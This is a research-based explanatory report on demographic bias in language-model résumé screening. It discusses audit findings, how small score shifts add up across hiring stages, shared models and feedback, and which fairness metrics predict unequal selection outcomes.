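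When one applicant in a pair was better qualified, the models' mistakes favoured the different groups at similar rates. This is expected in a ranking, because a small preference rarely outweighs a missing qualification. The same reasoning may also explain why comparing applicants did not widen the gap in Singapore, where the models could declare a tie.

### Why the studies disagree about direction

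The most widely quoted figure in this field comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan. They used models that turn text into lists of numbers to rank résumés by how closely they matched a job description. Across more than three million comparisons, the models selected white-associated names more often in 85.1% of tests. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* adds that the models selected Black-associated names more often in 8.6% of tests and both groups equally often in 6.3%.

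These percentages are the shares of tests in which one group led. The 85% figure is therefore not the share of white applicants who succeeded, or a white applicant's chance of beating a Black one. A small but steady shift could produce a share that high, and readers can infer little from it about how many applicants lost a place.

Later studies often find the opposite. An and colleagues found higher scores for women of both races. When Castleman and colleagues stated the applicants' demographics explicitly and allowed the models to decline, the models chose a white man over an equally qualified rival in 14% of pairs, compared with an average of 24% for members of the other groups. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that adding realistic context to the instructions produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female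 candidates.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they trained models to avoid older biases. This explanation fits the timing, but it remains a guess because none of these experiments varied the training. The pattern also varied by job, weakening or reversing for a sales job that required German.

Audits of the same model can find different biases. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

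Summaries of one experiment can also conflict. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) tested how language models assess job applicants. Keita and colleagues describe the result as moderate race and gender disparities among applicants for teaching jobs. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, write that the same team found insignificant differences.

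A statistically insignificant result may only mean that the study was too small. With a standard deviation of 8 points and a different résumé for every applicant, a study would need about 11,000 applicants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points. Using the same résumé with different names reduces that number, often greatly, because it removes most of the variation between applicants. But a test with a few dozen names can still miss a shift as small as the one in GPT-3.5.

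Which gender a model scores higher also depends on the question it is given. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five models was GPT-3.5, which had given women higher scores in the experiment by An and colleagues.

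Small shifts in salary estimates can affect every applicant, because there is no cut-off. If an employer followed the estimates, a woman who would otherwise receive $60,000 could receive roughly $600 to $1,700 less a year. But part of the gap comes from the different adjectives and job descriptions the researchers gave men and women. For instance, they called the men "decisive" and the women "empathetic". In a smaller test that used the same descriptions for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap.

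Anzenberg and colleagues report much larger disparities in selection. They had nine language models score roughly 10,000 real applications with the names masked, and counted applicants at or above the median score as selected. The lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.640 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.809 for DeepSeek R1.

These ratios do not measure a score shift, because the résumés belong to different people with different careers, and real differences in experience may account for some of the disparity. Each ratio also compares the lowest of seven groups with the highest, and with that many groups some extreme value is likely by chance. For GPT-4o, the lowest ratio, 0.774, compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants, while comparing Black applicants with white applicants in the same data gives 0.96. The four researchers work for Eightfold, whose own screening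 product did best in the comparison, with a ratio of 0.957.

### Large swings behind an average of zero

Score shifts can matter at a cut-off even when they average zero. In the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, Arabic names had almost no effect on the average rating. But men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than European men with the same profile when that profile matched the project perfectly, and about 0.045 points higher when it showed too little experience but matched in every other way.

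The two effects nearly cancel across all profiles, but a client shortlists from the top, where the effect is negative. The penalty there is very small, at 0.02 standard deviations, but a designer who looked only at the average would get its direction wrong.

Names can also change individual scores a lot without favouring any group. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models with Indian surnames, some of which are associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have special protection under India's constitution. They found no significant association between the type of surname and the score. They then searched the results for pairs of names that received very different scores.

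The table adds the cut-off that best reproduces each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject, which Roy and colleagues calculated separately.

| Model and job | Surname associated with a protected group | Other surname | Cut-off | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, mid-level IT | Pooja Nadar, 55 | Pooja Duraisamy, 78 | 73 | Duraisamy only |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, orthopaedic surgeon | Rahul Damor, 30 | Rahul Tiwari, 70 | 73 | Neither |
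| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior legal | Sneha Yadav, 78 | Sneha Jha, 55 | 56 | Yadav only |

The largest difference, 40 points, would not affect who goes forward at DeepSeek's cut-off, because both scores are below it. The two 23-point differences would each decide who goes forward, one against the protected group and one in its favour. In all three cases, both names received the same score on the original résumé, and their scores differed only after the researchers edited it.

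Roy and colleagues chose these pairs because they were extreme, and a search through so many names, jobs and models is bound to find some. Measuring how much of a gap is due to the name would also require scoring each résumé again with the same name to see how much the score varies. The examples show that a group average near zero does not guarantee a small shift for an individual applicant.

The number of people affected by these swings again depends on how many applicants score near the cut-off. Suppose scores have the 8-point spread and 35% selection rate from the experiment by An and colleagues, and changing the name has no average effect but moves individual scores up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 7% of applicants would then get a different decision under the other name, half of them gaining a place and half losing one. That is five times the 1.4-percentage-point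 loss that the systematic shift causes for Black men, but no group would be worse off.

When Roy and colleagues used American first names from five racial and ethnic groups in this audit, they found no significant differences in three of the models but 29 in Nemotron. For the same surgeon's résumé, Nemotron gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Both medians are far above Nemotron's cut-off of 56, so for that job the difference would matter only if an employer set a higher cut-off or ranked applicants by score.

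### Are other errors more important?

Names are arguably among the smaller problems with these systems. In the same audit, removing database experience from a software engineer's résumé lowered the score by 4 to 20 points, depending on the model. Since the job required that experience, such large differences in how much weight models give it will produce very different shortlists, whatever the applicants' names.

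The order of the résumés also has a large effect. When Roy and colleagues showed two résumés together, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between generated résumés for four professions. The order in which the résumés appeared usually had a stronger effect than gender. The models tended to favour the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weaker.

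For disparities between groups, however, the size of an error matters less than whether it consistently disadvantages the same group. If an employer randomises the order of the résumés, women and men are equally likely to get the favoured position, so over many applicants neither group gains from it. Randomising does not remove a preference for men's names, because a woman's résumé has a woman's name on it in either position.

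Randomising the order of applicants spreads the harm evenly between groups without reducing it, so a strong applicant in the wrong position still loses out. Yin and colleagues show that order can make a model choose an applicant it would otherwise rank lower, and they warn that shuffling or averaging does not reliably fix this.

A strong order effect can also hide a demographic one. Suppose a model compares two equal applicants with some random error, and its preference for one group is 0.2 times the standard deviation of that error. If position has no influence, the favoured group wins 57.9% of the time. Now add a position effect so strong that, without any group preference, the first applicant would win 93% of the time. With random order, the favoured group wins only 52.6% of comparisons, because position determines most of the results. An auditor might interpret 52.6% as near-equality.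 If the developer later removes the position effect and changes nothing else, the favoured group's win rate returns to 57.9%.

The cancellation also fails if the order isn't random. An employer might list applicants alphabetically by surname, and surnames differ between ethnic groups. Or the employer might sort the list by a score from an earlier stage, which may already contain a demographic shift. In either case, the position effect can affect one group more than others.

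Yin and colleagues also found that the models favoured certain names over others, even after the researchers accounted for the demographic group each name signalled. Shuffling cannot remove this effect. Like the effect of random order, it may even out between groups if each contains many different names. It is less likely to even out for an individual applicant, whose position changes between applications but whose name usually stays the same.

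## Do small shifts add up over many decisions?

If someone applies for twenty jobs and every employer scores her with the same model, any shift her name causes in her score recurs twenty times, even if such shifts cancel out across her demographic group. Small shifts can add up in four ways, each under a different condition.

| Route | How the shift adds up | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Several stages in one process | Each stage removes slightly more of one group | Later stages repeat the shift instead of correcting it |
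| Repeated decisions about one person | Small losses accumulate over months or years | The shift keeps the same direction from one decision to the next |
| Feedback | Past decisions become data for later scores | The system learns from outcomes that the shift has altered |
| Many organisations using one model | The same people get rejections everywhere | The organisations' scores agree, and people have few other options |

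### Several stages in one process

Suppose a company hires in five stages, each with an impact ratio of 0.95. The overall ratio is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so the process as a whole fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes it. If half of the favoured group passes each stage, a standardised shift of only 0.06 produces the 0.95 ratio. In that case, 313 of 10,000 applicants in the favoured group get a job, compared with 242 of 10,000 in the other group.

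The ratios multiply whenever each one covers only the people who reached that stage, but the later ratios may not stay at 0.95. An early shift sets a higher bar for one group, so the members who clear it are slightly better on average, and an accurate later stage will pass a larger share of them.

For example, a company's first hiring stage passes everyone above the average score but takes 0.1 standard deviations off women's scores. It passes 50% of men and 46% of equally good women, a ratio of 0.92. If the second stage measures the same quality without a shift and hires the best 10% of the original applicants, the early shift has no effect on who gets a job. Those applicants all passed the first stage easily, so the company hires 10% of each group. But if the second stage tests something unrelated to the first score, the women who passed do no better on it than the men, and the ratio of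 hiring rates stays at 0.92.

Small shifts also fail to add up when different stages favour different groups. If three of the five stages have a ratio of 0.95 and the other two favour the second group by the same factor, the overall ratio is 0.95.

### The promotion simulation of 1996

Small shifts can add up over repeated promotions. *Male-Female Differences* (Martell, Lane and Emrich, 1996) simulated a company with eight levels and equal numbers of men and women at the start. Men's and women's performance ratings came from the same bell curve, but men received a small bonus. Employees left at random, and the highest-rated people one level below replaced them. Women ended up with 35% of the top jobs when the bonus explained 1% of the variation in ratings, and 29% when it explained 5%.

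The "1%" in this result is easy to misread, because it is a share of the variance and not of the rating scale. With two groups of equal size, the conversion is:

share of variance = d² / (d² + 4)

Here d is the standardised shift, which is the difference between the groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation within each group. One per cent of the variance corresponds to a d of 0.20, and 5% to 0.46. GPT-3.5's penalty for Black men's résumés was about 0.04 standard deviations, a fifth of the smaller bonus in the simulation. If the 1996 results scale down to a shift of that size, the disfavoured group might get around 47% of the top jobs.

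Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the simulation and found that it produces its result only after decades of ordinary promotion cycles, and only if the gap in average ratings is constant, variation within each group is equal, and departures are infrequent and random. In their extended version, bias had less effect when more people left or when departures depended more on performance.

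Meldgin and colleagues also found that a difference in the spread of ratings can matter more than a difference in the average. If men's and women's ratings had the same average but men's had a 20% larger standard deviation, 4.8% of men and 2.3% of women would score above a cut-off two of the women's standard deviations above that average. If the spreads were equal and men instead received a bonus of 0.20 standard deviations, only 3.6% of men would score above it. The larger of these two effects would not show up in a word swap test that reports only the average shift.

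The effect of bias also depends on company structure. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) modelled companies with between 757 and 27,531 managers. Women generally did better in the smaller companies, where fewer rounds of competition separate the bottom from the top. Even a 5% bias left their share of the upper levels above 17%, the figure the simulation was meant to match. Dividing line jobs, which run the main business, from staff jobs, which support it, left the share of female chief executives at 25% to 30%. That share fell to between 5% and 10% only when the division was combined with the 5% bias.

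### Small biases in large-scale hiring

A small bias can also affect many people at once. *Bias in context* (Hardy, Tey and colleagues, 2022) combined recent experiments that varied both the gender and qualifications of job applicants. The bias against women was d = −0.30, while the difference between better and worse qualifications was d = 1.61. By the formula above, gender explains about 2% of the variation in ratings and qualifications about 39%.

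The researchers used these estimates to simulate hiring. For a firm that hires 8,000 people a year, a bias effect of 1% led to 32 more failed hires and about $2.8 million in lost productivity. That is one extra failure in every 250 hires and an average loss of $350 per hire. The total is large mainly because the firm hires so many people and the model's bias is in the same direction every time.

The firm also loses much less than the group does. Suppose the firm's ratings measure quality perfectly except for a shift of 0.20 standard deviations against women, half of the applicants are women, and the firm hires the top 10%. About 700 of the 8,000 jobs then go to men instead of women. But the women who lose out are only slightly better than the men who replace them, so the average quality of the firm's hires falls by less than 0.01 standard deviations.

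In general, the number of jobs that change hands grows in proportion to the shift, while the loss of quality grows with its square:

loss of quality per hire ≈ h × d² / 8

Here h is the hazard rate at the cut-off, about 1.75 when the firm hires the top 10%. Halving the shift halves the number of jobs women lose but cuts the firm's loss by three quarters. An employer that tracks only staff performance is therefore unlikely to notice a small shift.

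### Repeated decisions about one person

An individual is unlikely to notice it either. Suppose a freelancer's profile competes for 100 projects a year with a 35% chance each time, and a score shift lowers that chance by 1.4 percentage points, as it did for Black men in the GPT-3.5 experiment. The freelancer loses 1.4 projects a year on average, but luck typically moves the yearly total up or down by about five. The average loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so it takes more than a thousand decisions for the loss to match the usual effect of luck.

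That calculation assumes that chance affects each decision independently. If the same model scores every application, its error for a particular name recurs, and the freelancer could lose out for years even if the group's average shift is zero. A different model, or a later version of the same one, may not repeat the error.

### Scores that learn from earlier decisions

Feedback makes the shift itself grow. In a simple model, each round starts with the original shift δ and adds a fraction g of the previous round's total. If g is below 1, the total settles at δ / (1 − g), so a shift of 0.03 grows to 0.06 when g is 0.5 and to 0.30 when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the shift keeps growing until it reaches the end of the scale. A designer would have to measure g to know how far the shift will grow.

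Rankings that learn from clicks can greatly amplify a small shift, because people click mostly on what they see first. In the job-seeker example, a shift of 0.03 put three men above three equally relevant women, giving the men a mean exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. If clicks are proportional to exposure times relevance, the men average about 0.56 clicks per search and the women 0.31. If the site then uses those clicks as its new relevance scores, the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.25.

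The women's exposure doesn't fall further, since they were already in the bottom three places. But the ranking no longer depends on the original shift, so removing that shift from the scoring system would not bring them back up. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes this rich-get-richer effect and corrects the estimates by giving more weight to clicks on items that users were less likely to see. In the example, dividing each person's clicks by their exposure makes the six equal again. This works only if the site knows how much attention each position gets.

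Hiring models can also learn from past decisions. The vendor pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, trains each model on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the same role, so that it recognises applicants who play like them. If an earlier score shift affected who was hired, the new model can learn that shift from those employees, although pymetrics tries to remove bias from its models.

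Some simulations assume feedback. Emory University's *This Is How Everyday Sexism Could Stop You From Getting That Promotion* (2021) simulates ten years of promotions at an imaginary company that undervalues women's performance by 3%. It also assumes that women face more stereotyping as their numbers fall. The simulation can show the effects of that assumption, but it is not evidence that this happens at real companies.

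### When employers share a model

Suppose a person has an even chance of being accepted by each of ten employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same score and cut-off, that chance is 50%. She gets five acceptances on average in both cases, but with a shared score she gets either ten or none.

A shift of 0.04 standard deviations against her group raises the chance of rejection at each employer from 50% to 51.6%. If the employers decide independently, the chance of ten rejections rises from 0.10% to 0.13%, an increase of more than a third. If they share a score, it rises from 50% to 51.6%. Sharing a score therefore makes the ratio between the groups smaller but the absolute gap much larger, with 16 more people in every thousand rejected by all ten employers, compared with fewer than one when decisions are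 independent.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected if decisions were independent. A value of 1 means independence, and the value for the ten employers with an identical score would be 512. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the same data generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples. For racial groups, the values in census data stayed near 1. Agreement between models can therefore harm particular people without harming any racial group more than expected.

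Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on a shared model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, contrary to what Bommasani and colleagues expected.

Hiring data show some correlation between an applicant's screening outcomes across positions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, its models recommended against 41.8% of a position's applicants, which usually meant rejection. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. If the models had recommended against 41.8% of applicants independently for each position, the figure would be about 0.02%. Frequent applicants may have chosen stricter positions, which would explain some of the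 gap.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed the field experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent invented applications to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline's team had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in strength, and separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the weaker ones. Some of the excess at pymetrics may therefore reflect real differences in suitability, or at least differences that many employers would have acted on.

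Different language models also tend to agree. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job description. Each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had decided independently and 75% if they had all used the same model. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them, so the agreement may increase as models improve.

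In the newest study, *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) separate models' agreement about qualifications from their agreement about demographics. They had ten freely available models choose between two applicants for 760 invented vacancies. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age, and ran each choice 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model independently had an even chance of choosing an applicant less than half the time, about 1% of applicants would be excluded.

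The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants. Most of this increase probably comes from greater agreement about skills and experience. The correlation between the models' overall preferences rose by 0.377 on average, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092.

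The differences between groups come from bias, because every group had the same qualifications. After the further training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% and varied mostly by age. Older applicants averaged 20.1% and younger ones 14.5%. The age penalty was up to 12.7 percentage points in a single model, so the gap does not come only from tiny shifts adding up. The exclusion rate also overstates how many people would be left without work, because one of the two applicants in each comparison must lose, and an applicant who loses to one strong rival might beat the next.

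### What happens to the people left out?

Applicants are less likely to be rejected everywhere if they can apply to employers that use different models. If the ten employers in the earlier example use m independent scores between them, the chance that all ten reject an applicant is 0.5ᵐ, so adding one employer that decides independently halves that chance.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether applying elsewhere helps by having pymetrics score 939 of its past applicants with 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also drew positions at random from those that similar applicants had applied for. An applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even then, a recommendation only gets an applicant considered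 for an interview.

Some people may have no practical way to avoid being scored repeatedly by the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs and eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

The paper focuses on who ends up with a job, and someone rejected early on may still be hired later. Firms that use the same strict cut-off will all reject the same people, even if that leaves posts empty. But firms that need to fill their posts must move down the list when their first choices go elsewhere. Ten such firms with one post each and a shared ranking will hire the top ten people, just as a single firm with ten posts would. A score shift still affects who is in the top ten, but sharing the ranking does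 not reduce the number of people hired.

Firms can lose from sharing a ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranked the candidates itself, it would get its own first choice whenever the two rankings disagreed about who was best. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which both firms choose it but would hire better people on average if neither did.

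This result holds even without a demographic shift, and it does not show how large the loss is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that shared algorithms seem to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. A small total loss can still fall mainly on one group, as it does in the 8,000-job example.

### The dispute over small effects

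Psychologists studying the Implicit Association Test have argued for years about whether small effects add up. The test infers people's unconscious attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. One review found an average correlation of 0.236 between scores on its race versions and discriminatory behaviour, and another found 0.148. At the lower figure, the test explains about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If test scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, people with above-average bias scores would then show above-average discrimination about 55% of the time.

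Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, argued that even the lower correlation could matter, because small effects can reach many people at once or affect the same person repeatedly. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the test predicts discrimination poorly even in the laboratory. They objected that Greenwald and his co-authors relied on thought experiments and assumed that the effect stays systematic in real life, despite many other influences. Mitchell and Oswald made a similar point about hidden assumptions when they later co-wrote the replication of the promotion simulation.

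Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the effect is steady enough outside the laboratory for the arithmetic to apply. Oswald and his co-authors have the stronger argument here. Without evidence of a consistent effect in real decisions, multiplying a small correlation by millions of people shows only what could happen.

Their objection is weaker when applied to software. A word swap test measures the shift in the score directly, so nobody has to infer behaviour from a separate test of attitudes. Many scoring systems also produce the same shift every time the same text is scored. If one such system makes a million automatic decisions at a fixed cut-off, it is reasonable to multiply its measured effect per decision by a million.

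The objection still holds across different systems. Résumé audits differ on which race or gender language models favour, and shifts in opposite directions largely cancel. If five of ten independent employers score an applicant's group 0.04 standard deviations lower and the other five score it 0.04 higher, the chance of ten rejections is 0.097%, compared with 0.098% with no shift. The case that shifts add up is stronger for age, because all ten assistant models that Bone and colleagues tested favoured younger applicants.

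## Which bias measurements predict unequal outcomes?

Audits most often report the average score gap, the difference between two groups' mean scores. In a word swap test, this gap is the score shift δ. Adding up a shift over many decisions makes sense only if it predicts those decisions, and even an exactly measured average can fail to predict them.

Suppose two screening systems score the same 100 résumés, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.70. With one group's names on the résumés, both systems score 20 résumés at 0.90, 30 at 0.75 and 50 at 0.30. Switching to another group's names lowers 30 scores by 0.10 in each system, so the average falls by 0.03 in both. In one system, the 30 résumés that scored 0.75 drop to 0.65, and the selection rate falls from 50% to 20%. In the other, 30 of the résumés that scored 0.30 drop to 0.20, and the selection rate stays at 50%.

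The gap in selection rates averages 3 percentage points over all cut-offs in both systems, as the result of Jiang and colleagues implies. But in one system the gap occurs only at cut-offs between 0.65 and 0.75, a range that includes the employer's cut-off. In the other, it occurs only between 0.20 and 0.30.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training fairer classifiers, proves that no fixed multiplier can convert the gap between two groups' average scores into the gap between their selection rates. If everyone in one group scores 0.49 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.50 selects none of the first group and all of the second. If the groups score 0.60 and 0.95, the average scores differ by 0.35, but the same cut-off selects everyone in both groups.

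### Rank-biserial correlation by hand

Rank-biserial correlation is the share of cross-group pairs in which the group A member scores higher, minus the share in which that member scores lower. It ignores the size of score differences.

| Rank | Score | Group | Members of the other group ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | A | 3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 0.88 | A | 2 |
| 4 | 0.86 | B | 1 |
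| 5 | 0.84 | B | 1 |
| 6 | 0.30 | A | 0 |

There are 3 × 3 = 9 cross-group pairs. Group A wins 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 of them and group B wins 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so:

r = 5/9 − 4/9 = 0.11

The value is 1 if every member of group A ranks above every member of group B, and −1 if the order is reversed. A tied pair counts for neither group.

The average score gap has the opposite sign to the selection gap. Group A averages 0.70, below group B's 0.87, because one person in group A scored 0.30. An employer with three places would still choose two people from group A, and the person who scored 0.30 would not have been chosen even with a score of 0.80.

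### The comparison across ten language models

*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested how well four metrics predict who gets selected. It used ten freely available language models, now old, from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to a version of Llama 3 (70 billion).

For the résumé task, GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés of varying quality for each of four jobs. The researchers added names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic men and women, and asked each model whether the candidate was a good fit. The score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They then simulated 1,800 rounds of top-k selection, each with eight candidates, one from each group.

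In the essay task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5. The writers were native speakers and learners from ten Asian countries and territories. Each of the 1,200 rounds had a pool of ten essays.

Cyberey and colleagues compared each group with white men or with native speakers, separately for every model and every job or essay topic, which gave 280 comparisons for résumés and 200 for essays. The table shows how strongly each metric correlated with the gap in selection rates when only the top candidate was selected. In the "qualified" columns, both the metric and the selection rates cover only strong résumés, or only essays that human raters scored above average.

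| Metric | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Earth mover's distance is how far, on average, one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, and Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how little two distributions overlap. Neither shows which group scores higher, so the researchers compared both with the absolute size of the selection gap.

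In résumé screening, the average score gap explains less than 2% of the variation in selection gaps (a correlation of 0.13, squared), while rank-biserial correlation explains about 74%. The average gap was only a slightly better predictor when more candidates were selected. Its correlation with selection gaps stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number selected (k) rose from 1 to 5.

A group with a higher average score could even be selected less often. In *The Mismeasure of Man and Models*, the first version of the paper, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) report that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave Black and Hispanic men higher average scores than white men. Yet when two of the eight candidates won places, white men's selection rate was 7 percentage points above Black men's and 3 points above Hispanic men's.

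For the financial analyst and retail jobs, the two models with the most unequal selection scored as the least biased on all three metrics: average gap, earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence. An auditor who used these metrics to choose a model could therefore pick one of the most unequal.

Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because their scores are distributed differently. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical. Most résumé scores were high, with a long tail of very low ones, as in the list of six. Scores in the tail strongly affect the average, but they belong to candidates who would not have been selected anyway. Among the top candidates, differences too small to affect the average determine who is selected.

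This account is plausible, but the two tasks differ in other ways. The résumé groups had the same qualifications, whereas native speakers and learners wrote different essays, probably of different quality. Large, real differences are easier for any metric to detect. The comparison also pools ten models without adjusting for the spread of each model's scores. A gap of 0.01 is large if a model's scores all lie between 0.97 and 0.99, but trivial if they span the whole scale. The standardised shift, δ/σ, would correct for this, but Cyberey and colleagues did not test it. Dividing by σ would not fix every failure, because it cannot change the sign of a misleading average.

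### How much of the advantage is built in?

Rank-biserial correlation has an advantage over other measures in predicting unequal outcomes because it is calculated from the same ranking that decides who is selected. When one candidate from each group competes for one place, it equals the gap in selection rates, because each group's selection rate is the share of pairings in which its candidate ranks higher.

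If two groups share a longer list without ties, the gap in their selection rates averages exactly r/2 across all shortlist lengths, from one to the whole list. In the list of six, the gaps for shortlists of one to six are 1/3, 0, 1/3, 0, −1/3 and 0. They average 0.056, which is half of the list's r of 0.11.

The score gap therefore averages over all cut-offs, while rank-biserial correlation averages over all shortlist lengths. When scores cluster, most cut-offs fall in ranges where nobody scores. In the list of six, the empty range between 0.30 and 0.84 covers more than half of the scale and accounts for group A's whole deficit. Shortlist lengths have no such empty ranges, because each extra place adds a person.

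Results from direct comparisons support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues had the models choose between pairs of résumés, the "average gap" was the share of pairs in which the model consistently preferred group A's candidate, so it already measured how often that group won. It predicted selection almost as well as rank-biserial correlation did (0.85 against 0.86), but less well among qualified candidates (0.68 against 0.90).

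An average over all shortlist lengths can still mislead an employer who uses only one length. Rank-biserial correlation (r) gives a swap between 1st and 2nd place the same weight as one between 5th and 6th. Suppose candidates from two groups are ranked A, B, B, B, A, A. Group A wins three of the nine pairs between groups and loses six, so r is −0.33, yet a group A candidate takes the only place on a shortlist of one.

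With a fixed cut-off, r can predict unequal outcomes as poorly as the average score gap does. In the two-system screening example, r is 0.09 for the system that cuts one group's selection rate from 50% to 20%, and 0.15 for the system that selects both groups equally. The second system has the higher r because the scores it lowers start in the largest cluster, where they lose more comparisons.

### Metrics for toxicity scores that need no cut-off

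The developers of a toxicity scorer usually can't test the cut-off that will be used, because each website chooses its own. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes five metrics for this situation. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) explains that an earlier metric from the same team could hide bias when the share of toxic comments differed between groups. The new metrics avoid this problem because each compares only two kinds of comment.

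Three of the five bias measurements use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The other two, called average equality gaps, compare scores for comments that should score alike.

| Metric | Comments compared | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless, both mentioning the group | 1 |
| BPSN AUC | Toxic without the group, harmless mentioning it | 1 |
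| BNSP AUC | Toxic mentioning the group, harmless without it | 1 |
| Negative average equality gap | Harmless mentioning the group, harmless without it | 0 |
| Positive average equality gap | Toxic mentioning the group, toxic without it | 0 |

A low BPSN AUC indicates a risk of false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC indicates a risk of false negatives. The average equality gap is calculated separately for harmless and toxic comments. It is the probability that a random comment mentioning the group scores higher than a random comment that doesn't, minus one half. Without ties, this equals half the rank-biserial correlation.

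Borkan and colleagues tested the metrics on simulated scores. In one case, they shifted a group's scores upward by an amount they call "small", meaning small compared with the distance between harmless and toxic comments. All three AUCs were at least 0.99, and only the average equality gaps, both 0.42, showed the shift. A gap of 0.42 means that a comment about the group scores higher than a comment from the rest in 92% of pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, that requires a shift of about two standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would produce a gap of only 0.03. In another case, the group's scores had the same average as the rest but a wider spread. None of the five metrics showed a problem, although some cut-offs would produce different outcomes for the groups. The higher and lower scores cancel out, just as individual score changes can average to zero.

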